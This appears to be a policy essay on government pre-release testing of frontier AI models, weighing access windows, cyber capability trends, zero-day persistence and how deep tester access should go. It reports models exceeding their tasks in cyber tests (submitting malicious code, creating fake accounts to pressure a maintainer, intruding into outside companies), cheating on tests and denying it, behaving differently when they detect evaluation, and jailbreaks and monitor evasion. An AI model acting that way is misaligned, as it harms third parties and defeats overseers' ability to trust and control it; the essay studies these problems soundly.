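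### Measuring Mythos Preview

Testing can be useful even if the developer changes nothing, because other people need to know how dangerous a model is. The tests in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

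The harder test was an attack on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete an attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

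These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against good defences.

UK AISI's account does not mention any change that Anthropic made in response to the testing. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. The main benefit of the testing was an independent check on Anthropic's claims about its own product, since a company may gain from exaggerating such claims. Few other outsiders could have checked them because the model was restricted to selected partners.

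The testers therefore needed access to a restricted model, but they do not seem to have needed secret information. UK AISI has described its simulated networks in a public paper, and private companies do comparable work. For example, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 has sections on hacking tests by the company Irregular and on tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

A test result can also go out of date before release. After its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not completed, in 3 of 10.

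METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for its ability to help with AI research, using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. It recorded its observations on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November (METR, 2026), so a developer can clearly give a private body a model long before the public hears about it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. A public tester might be more independent, provided it is free to publish.

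### How long a useful test takes

The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

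Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, takes time. In one experiment for its trends report, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a leading model for hacking tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model did not change.

If an agency gets a new model for 30 days and spends the first 14 on this kind of preparation, it has 16 days left to run the tests, report the flaws, wait for repairs and test again. At the roughly weekly pace of UK AISI's meetings with OpenAI, that allows about two rounds of repair. Testers can save time by reusing tools from earlier models and doing some of the work in parallel, so 30 days is still useful. But UK AISI's collaboration with OpenAI, the most productive one published, lasted about three months.

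The developers also favour longer arrangements. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and Anthropic said that sustained contact lets outside teams find more complex flaws. This may be partly because ongoing testing does not have to finish before a launch. But testers who know a system well plausibly do find more flaws, which is a reason to start the work before the access window opens and continue after it closes.

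More days of testing would not fix every problem. UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a larger computing budget would probably have produced a higher score. On a separate set of shorter tasks, the model completed the six longest every time, so testers could not use those tasks to find out where its abilities end, even with more time.

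### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. This is becoming harder to assume because some models detect that they are being tested and testers are finding models harder to monitor.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) is about monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In tests of unreleased models since May, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

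For the 2025 trends report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. It found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitors might have missed some sandbagging.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 suggests that the model's awareness of being tested often affects what it does. In 43% of the records, readouts of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the test results for this awareness without knowing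 whether it made the model act better or worse, and by how much.

This problem affects hacking scores less than tests of good behaviour. A model that takes over a 32-step network has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the situation. The tester learns less if the model fails or politely declines to cause harm. Even a success needs checking, because the model may have cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one set of UK AISI hacking tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. According to UK AISI, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

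A model can also behave worse because it thinks its surroundings aren't real. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that models in its hacking tests had acted against people outside the tests. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with hacking safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

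In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe everything is simulated.

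The test design may be partly responsible. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the same evaluation, points out that nobody had explicitly told the models how they were allowed to use the internet. UK AISI lists this as a possible cause.

The incident revealed something important about how these models behave, but learning this did not require government secrets. Other organisations had similar accidents in their own tests. The incident also showed that government testing carries its own risks. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It reported the incident in early August and could resume most testing only around 1 October. An entire 30-day access window could have fallen within the pause.

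### Repairs without compulsion

Government testers can warn a developer about a danger, but under these arrangements they cannot stop a release. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. CAISI's agreements likewise rely on voluntary improvements. If a company disagrees with a finding, or would lose too much money by acting on it, it can release the model anyway.

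Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that developers did fix the flaws. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day with no legal order, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards when a narrower patch would have fixed the immediate problem. Both companies gave testers internal documents and unprotected models. They might have been slower to share these with an agency that could block their products. Developers also have their own reasons to want safe products, since an attack on their users would be expensive and embarrassing.

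This reply is convincing for flaws that a company can repair at reasonable cost. But the developers chose which examples to publish, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes postponing a release because of what government testers found. Repairs are also voluntary, and UK AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer put into them. This helps explain why basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

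Some dangers are harder to address because no patch can remove them. Anthropic could not delete Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so it restricted the model. UK AISI does not claim to have prompted this costly precaution. No published case yet shows what a developer would do if it disagreed with government testers who recommended a similar restriction.

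## Estimating how much advantage an access window gives

The signed American order allows an access window of up to 30 days. The draft that Trump rejected in May 2026 allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry", since the rest of the draft had survived almost unchanged. In June, before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company delayed the public launch by roughly two weeks, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*.

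Nobody on either side seems to have published an estimate of what a government could do with 14, 30 or 90 days of early access. Rough estimates are possible, but they depend on whom the government is ahead of. Its lead over the developer's partners and the public ends when they receive the model, while its lead over a rival state that cannot get the model lasts until that state has something comparable, which may take much longer.

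### A month on the trend line

METR, the non-profit that tested an early Mythos 5.2, tracks AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. If progress is steady, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/109.5) in *d* days. Over 30 days it grows by a factor of about 1.21, so a government with a 30-day lead might have a model with a 12-hour horizon while everyone else has one with a 10-hour horizon.

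The doubling time is uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated it at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days over its whole record. The table shows the factor for each proposed window at all three rates.

| Doubling time | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| 131 days (January 2026, models since 2023) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.61 |
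| 196 days (January 2026, whole record) | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |

On any of these rates a 30-day lead is modest, and a 90-day lead is worth having.

These factors are only a rough guide to skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The irregular stretch lies between 2 and 30 minutes, well below what current models can do, so it probably has little effect on the estimate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious problem. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that at an 80% success rate the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too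 long. A constant error of that kind would cancel out of a ratio, but he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts, which would make a month's lead worth less than 1.21.

The factor of 1.21 is also calculated as if models improved a little every day, but they arrive in steps. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and stays on METR's trend. Each model then has about 2.16 times the time horizon of the last one. A government with a 30-day window has that full advantage for one month and none for the next three, which gives a geometric mean of 1.21. An intelligence service can save its hardest target for the month when it is ahead, so the average need not matter to it.

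### When one model is a jump

Some model releases are much bigger advances than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

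If hacking ability doubled as fast as METR's time horizons, seven months of progress would multiply it by about 3.9, and the interval would run from 1.8 to 12. This conversion is crude because Epoch AI's index does not measure time horizons, but it shows that 1.21 could greatly understate the advantage of having such a model for a month. A government cannot know in advance when such a model will arrive. A window of the same length for every model would give the agency a small lead most of the time and occasionally a very large one.

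The seven-month figure measures distance from the trend, and the nearest competitor may be closer. Someone using GPT-5.5 in May 2026 was less than seven months behind a Mythos Preview user. Some people thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes this confusion partly to tests of an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger at writing exploits.

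The jump also seems to have been mainly in exploiting flaws. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding them. Recorded high and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million in usage credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and reported four false positives.

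In an earlier collaboration, Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly released model, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, according to Anthropic. Those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025. So an agency looking for zero-days can find many of them with a model that anyone can buy. Its main gains from a model like Mythos Preview are the ability to turn those flaws into attacks and less time wasted on false alarms.

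### How long until others catch up

A hostile state that cannot use American models directly can wait for a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It can then strip out the safeguards and use the model in private. The length of the wait is a reasonable first estimate of the state's disadvantage.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, which take longer and require more planning, it most closely matched a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had fewer tests of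 this second kind and treated them as weaker evidence. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview had just made.

By October they had nearly done so. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the next model from the same developer, Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They put the lag at six to seven months, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, goes a little further. It says that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after its announcement. In the paper's simulated tests, simple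 techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

If a rival state gets a comparable open model six months after an American release, a 30-day access window gives the NSA a seven-month lead over that state. Six of those months come from American developers already being ahead. Over a friendly government or a security company that gets the model on release day, the NSA's lead is one month, all of it due to the window. The window therefore has its largest relative effect on allies and domestic firms, although its supporters justify it by competition with China.

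This estimate may overstate the lead over China, whose intelligence services could have better models than the ones its companies publish. Those services may also be able to use American models through ordinary accounts after release, though with the safeguards on.

### Zero-days outlast the window

An agency's lead in models ends when other people get the model, but any software flaws it has found and kept secret stay useful until someone else finds them and the software's maker repairs them.

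If an agency holds 100 zero-days and others rediscover a share *r* of the remaining ones in each period, 100(1 − *r*)^*t* are still secret after *t* periods. The best-known estimate of *r* is from a study of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimates that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. At that rate about 94 of the 100 would remain secret after one year and 75 after five, so the zero-days an intelligence service found during a month of exclusive access could supply it for a decade.

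Their data come from a time when people did nearly all the searching. If every software maker and every rival service has a capable model, the rate must be higher, though it is hard to say by how much. At an illustrative rate of 20% a month, about 80 of 100 flaws would still be secret after one month, 26 after six and 7 after a year.

| Assumed rediscovery rate | Still secret after 6 months | After 1 year |
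|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND, 2017) | 97 | 94 |
| 20% a month (illustration) | 26 | 7 |

Exclusive access would slow rediscovery for a while. If rediscovery stayed at RAND's rate during a 30-day window and rose to 20% a month once partners received the model, about 9 flaws would remain after a year instead of 7. The window mainly affects how large the stock is at the start and has little effect on how long it lasts.

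Nobody appears to have measured a rediscovery rate for AI, but there are some clues from 2026. The maintainers' experience with curl suggests that different AI tools find largely the same flaws, although it could also mean that curl had few left. Epoch AI notes that, according to the security company Aisle, even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a publicised flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. A flaw is also unlikely to stay secret if the software's maker searches hard enough. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Any intelligence service with a private collection of Firefox flaws probably lost much of it that month.

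Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". If that is right, RAND's rate is far too low for well-maintained software. But an experiment published in October suggests that Firefox still had zero-days to find. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the browser. Months after Mozilla's work with a stronger model, GLM-5.3's attacks on the newest versions depended partly on a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla patched it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.

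The rate surely differs between programs as well. Few organisations can put as much effort into their code as Mozilla does, so a flaw in an obscure industrial controller may stay secret for years while one in a browser lasts weeks. This makes a single value of *r* misleading. The easy flaws are found first, and those left after a year are likely to be the hardest to find or in software that nobody checks.

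### What shrinks the advantage

All of these estimates generously assume that an agency can use a model fully from the first day, but CISA waited two months for full access to Mythos Preview. To speed up adoption at the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An agency that took 30 days to deploy an unreleased model would use up the whole access window before most of its staff could log in. A small team of specialists could start much sooner, and may be all that a foreign intelligence operation needs. Slow adoption therefore probably weakens defensive use, which involves many systems and offices, more than offensive use.

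Learning to use a model well also takes time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results both to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved techniques for steering them and filtering out noise. An agency that has never worked with such a model would spend part of its access window learning these techniques.

Computing power limits broad searches more than single attacks. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on their Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, after which attacking each new version cost only about $1,000. They spent a similar total on Google Chrome and never broke in. An agency could easily afford either amount. But without a budget closer to the one Anthropic gave its partners, an agency might be able to check only a small part of a government's software in 30 days.

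Those who get similar capabilities later may also pay less to use them. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker on these networks, but a rival with a slightly worse model can buy many more attempts for the same money.

Fast patching does the most to shrink an offensive lead, because attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack everyone who has not yet updated. Writing such attacks used to require scarce expertise. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of the 18 recent Firefox patches Anthropic gave it, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3 has made some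 of this ability available to anyone. In the Firefox experiment it had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest took 12 hours.

Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which leaves several days for such an attack to work. A ministry that installs updates every three months is exposed for far longer. An intelligence service can often keep using a zero-day against such targets after a patch is released, so it could still exploit more than the 7 flaws remaining in the illustration.

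### Choosing a length

Shortening the access window does little to prevent spying. If a model can produce a working attack in a day or two, 14 days is plenty for an agency that already knows its target, and the results may last for months or years. A shorter window harms testing more, because each round of repairs depends on the developer's engineers as well as the testers, and 30 days allows only about two rounds. Going from 30 days to 14 would therefore reduce safety more than it would limit spying. To prevent agencies from keeping a secret stock of flaws, the rules on disclosing them matter more than the length of the window.

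A longer exclusive window also gives defenders outside government less time to prepare. Suppose a comparable open-weight model will arrive 4 to 7 months after the developer is ready to give its own model to partners, regardless of what the US government does. During those months, hospitals, banks and software makers can make repairs before attackers have a comparable tool. If the partners must wait for the government to finish, a 14-day window uses up 7 to 12% of that time, a 30-day window 14 to 25%, and a 90-day window 42 to 74%. The industry officials who objected to 90 days had commercial reasons, but if this estimate is correct, they were also right about security.

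This disadvantage arises only if the window delays the partners' access. If the developer would have kept the model in-house for another month anyway, the partners lose nothing when the government gets access. Testers and defenders can evidently work at the same time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

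The 90-day proposal makes more sense as a limit on testing than as a period of exclusive use. Officials could allow up to 90 days of testing where a model needs it, starting while the developer is still working on the model, and keep the exclusive period to a week or two. They could also set the length of that period by how far the model is ahead of the capability trend. A model on the trend line hardly justifies any wait, but a longer wait before public release might be justified for one that early tests place seven months ahead, although software makers would also need that model most urgently.

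## Deciding what access to hand over

A developer that agrees to early testing must decide how much access to give the testers, from an ordinary user login to a copy of the whole model. Deeper access generally makes tests better, but it also gives an agency more to use against other countries and thieves more to steal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different forms of access affect misuse and theft among its unanswered research questions, and judgements about those risks still rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

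Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how far inside a model an outside evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and permission to train it further. White-box access opens up the whole model. The security risks they discuss are mostly leaks of a company's secrets. Giving access to a government with an intelligence service adds the risk that an authorised user may use the model against a foreign target.

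### Queries, with and without refusals

The simplest arrangement lets testers send queries through the developer's interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Testers can look for jailbreaks and dangerous abilities while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the developer's servers. The agency gets the same access that paying customers will have later, and meets the same refusals. Someone could still distil the model by collecting its answers, but that takes many queries, and the developer would normally see them.

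This method can miss dangerous answers because nobody can try every question. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. Such query-only tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

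Charnock and colleagues count a reduced-safeguard version as black-box access too, since testers still see only questions and answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups it separately, with training data and source code. A reduced-safeguard version adds little risk of theft if it stays on the developer's servers. For espionage, though, it is probably the biggest single step in access, because an operator wants a model that doesn't refuse to write attacks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

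Testers need access to unprotected models. Anthropic gave the American and British government institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The institutes could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could also use the unprotected versions to score precisely how harmful the answers were.

A developer can reduce the danger by removing only the safeguards relevant to a test. A model trained without refusals will help with almost anything, but the developer can add separate filters. A biology team could then use a model that answers every question about viruses while a filter still blocks requests to hack a mail server.

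### The model's reasoning and permission to retrain it

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Testers who can read this chain of thought can often tell whether a model failed at a task or chose not to try. This has become more important as models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Access to the chain of thought would help an operator a little, by showing why an attack had failed. It also adds some risk of theft, because the reasoning is probably more useful for training a rival model than the answers alone.

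The reasoning of the developer's monitors, which UK AISI read at OpenAI, is more sensitive. OpenAI says this access helped the institute find failures that would have been much harder for real attackers to find. Anthropic similarly showed testers its classifiers' scores as they worked. Such access speeds up testing, but it also teaches people how to get past a company's monitoring. An intelligence officer who learned this in March could use the public product in June without being flagged, unless the developer had fixed the weaknesses by then. It makes sense to give this information only to the people testing the filters.

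Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a better estimate of the worst a model could do. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers will be able to modify. But an agency could fine-tune a model on its own collection of exploits and get a better hacking tool than the developer made. The developer can limit this risk by running the training on its own servers, checking the examples and deleting the altered model when the test ends.

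Grey-box access may also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. With these, a tester can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to turn up in 30,000 attempts. Some sampling is still necessary, because the model could word the same answer in many ways. Log-probabilities are of little use to a spy, but they do carry a theft risk, because researchers have used them to work out hidden details such as a model's size.

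### Copies on government machines

A weapons scientist testing whether a model could correct a flaw in a real design would have to enter classified information, which cannot go to a company's servers. One solution is to install a copy of the model in a classified facility, where the CAISI agreements allow testing. An analyst could use the same copy to ask about a real foreign network, drawing on secret intelligence about it, and nobody at the company could see. The copy also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from, even if the facility is better guarded than the developer's offices.

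A developer could keep control of the weights even when a copy of the model sits in a classified building. Its own cleared engineers could administer the machines and limit the agency's testers to sending queries. Secure enclaves, hardware that keeps data private even from the computer's owner, may eventually protect the weights by technical means. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

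Handing over the weights removes nearly every limit on how the agency can use the model. The agency could copy it, remove its refusals, train it for particular missions and keep running it after the agreement ended. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

The safety argument for handing over weights is that testers could look inside the model. They could search its internal activity for signs of deception, or alter that activity to see whether hidden abilities appear. In open-weight models, researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that they missed entirely when they only questioned the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, argued in comments on draft European rules that access to weights and infrastructure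 is particularly important for dangers that testing through an interface cannot identify.

However, testers can examine a model's internals without having their own copy. A developer can let them run these tests through a special interface, or on its premises, without transferring the weights. This meets most of the safety reasons for giving testers access. There may be exceptions, such as a test that needs both classified data and access to the model's internals, or a tester with reason to suspect that the developer is not showing the real model. A sealed copy or an inspection at the developer's site would usually handle these cases more safely than a transfer of the weights.

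### Limits on users, targets and time

A developer and an agency can narrow any of these forms of access, starting by giving each account to one named person. If twenty people share a login, nobody can tell later whether a tester or an operator asked for an exploit. Charnock and colleagues recommend practices from other industries, including accounts that expire after an agreed period and rules that let evaluators see only what their task requires.

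In cyber tests, the choice of target probably matters most. Simulated networks should be the default. Tests on real third-party software can uncover zero-days, so they should run on an isolated machine, with a prior agreement about reporting flaws. Live systems that other people run should be off limits without the owner's permission.

A government test range needs sandboxes, limits on network access and restricted permissions as well as written rules about targets, because the model may ignore the rules. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and that Anthropic confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. OpenAI later tightened all three controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

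Computing quotas limit how much a team can do with the model. They work well against an agency quietly searching thousands of programs for flaws, but poorly against a single attack on a target it has already chosen. A quota should be based on what the test plan requires, with some allowance for failed runs.

Logging is harder to settle because an audit trail of each user's requests would make misuse easier to find, but a developer that can read the trail also learns the test questions and could train its next model on them. The European Union can require developers to open their models for evaluation, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation require. This protects the evaluation but makes misuse by the testers harder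 to find. An agency with operational colleagues would do better to keep complete logs where neither the testers nor the developer can change them, and let an inspector read them.

The parties also have to decide what testers may keep. Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs the scores and descriptions of the methods. Working exploits, jailbreaks and fine-tuned copies of the model are much more dangerous to store, and testers rarely need them once the developer or software maker has confirmed a fix.

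An end date should leave enough time for the test. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The full 30-day American window contains 20 to 22 business days, leaving aside public holidays, so it only just meets that standard. Evaluators often get less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

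Access to a reduced-safeguard version should have its own end date, separate from the model's release. The public version refuses to write attacks, so an agency that keeps a version without those refusals still has an advantage after release.

### What is public about the American terms

NIST has disclosed few terms of the CAISI agreements beyond those on reduced-safeguard versions and classified testing. CAISI may assess models before and after release, and the parties drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to allow quick responses to advances in AI.

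The full texts of the agreements do not appear to be public. NIST's announcement does not specify which officials may use a model, what they may use it on, how much computing power they may use, who logs their work, what they may keep or when access ends. It also does not mention a ban on operational use. The agreements may contain all of these limits, and if they do, the government could publish most of them without revealing any test questions.

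Somewhat more is known about the framework under the June executive order, though only through unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework would restrict employees' access to models during the 30-day review, store the models in high-security environments and require detailed logs of who uses them. These are sensible protections against theft and insiders, but a list of names and login times would not show whether someone had tested the model or used it to attack a foreign ministry. People familiar with the discussions also told Axios that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Testing a model later makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to fix any problems.

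Attempts to obtain the text have mostly failed. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal agencies for it in August and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Later that month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to the AI critic Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

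Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Even if the cyber benchmarks have to stay secret, rules such as a ban on testers attacking live networks probably don't.

The European regulation shows that a government can publish such terms. The regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, does not cap the depth of access, which can include weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. But when the Commission requests a model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for granting access, and the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The UK government has published its *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, so readers can see that it serves both safety and economic advantage. It covers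 security work with UK AISI and promises British scientists priority access to some of the company's research tools.

### Matching access to purpose

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can be used to confirm a developer's results, add an independent method or supply expertise the developer lacks. None of these purposes automatically requires deep access. For example, the nuclear officials who helped Anthropic build its filter supplied rare expertise for a product already in use.

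The table gives the least access that would usually serve each purpose. The assignments are a judgement, and an unusual model may justify more.

| Purpose | Least access that serves it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check a developer's claims about its safeguards | Queries to the version meant for release, and the developer's own test results | Ends with the report |
| Measure the most a model can do in one subject | Reduced-safeguard version through the interface, with its reasoning visible | Filters for other subjects stay on |
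| Find holes in filters | Protected and unprotected versions, filter scores and the monitors' reasoning | Only for the team testing filters |
| Look for hidden abilities or backdoors | Fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals, on the developer's servers | Developer deletes altered copies |
| Ask classified questions | Sealed copy in a classified facility | Only for the subject of the test |
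| Repair government systems | Queries, with hacking filters relaxed for approved staff | Only software the government runs |
| Compare American and foreign models | Queries after release | No early access |

None of the testing or repair work in the table requires giving an agency its own unrestricted copy of the weights. Foreign intelligence is not in the table because it is neither testing nor repair. A government that wants an unreleased model for spying should have to ask for that access separately, so that the developer knows what it is agreeing to.

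### One model, two tests

Suppose a developer gives a government a model on 1 March and plans to release it to partners on 31 March. One team tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another tests its hacking ability.

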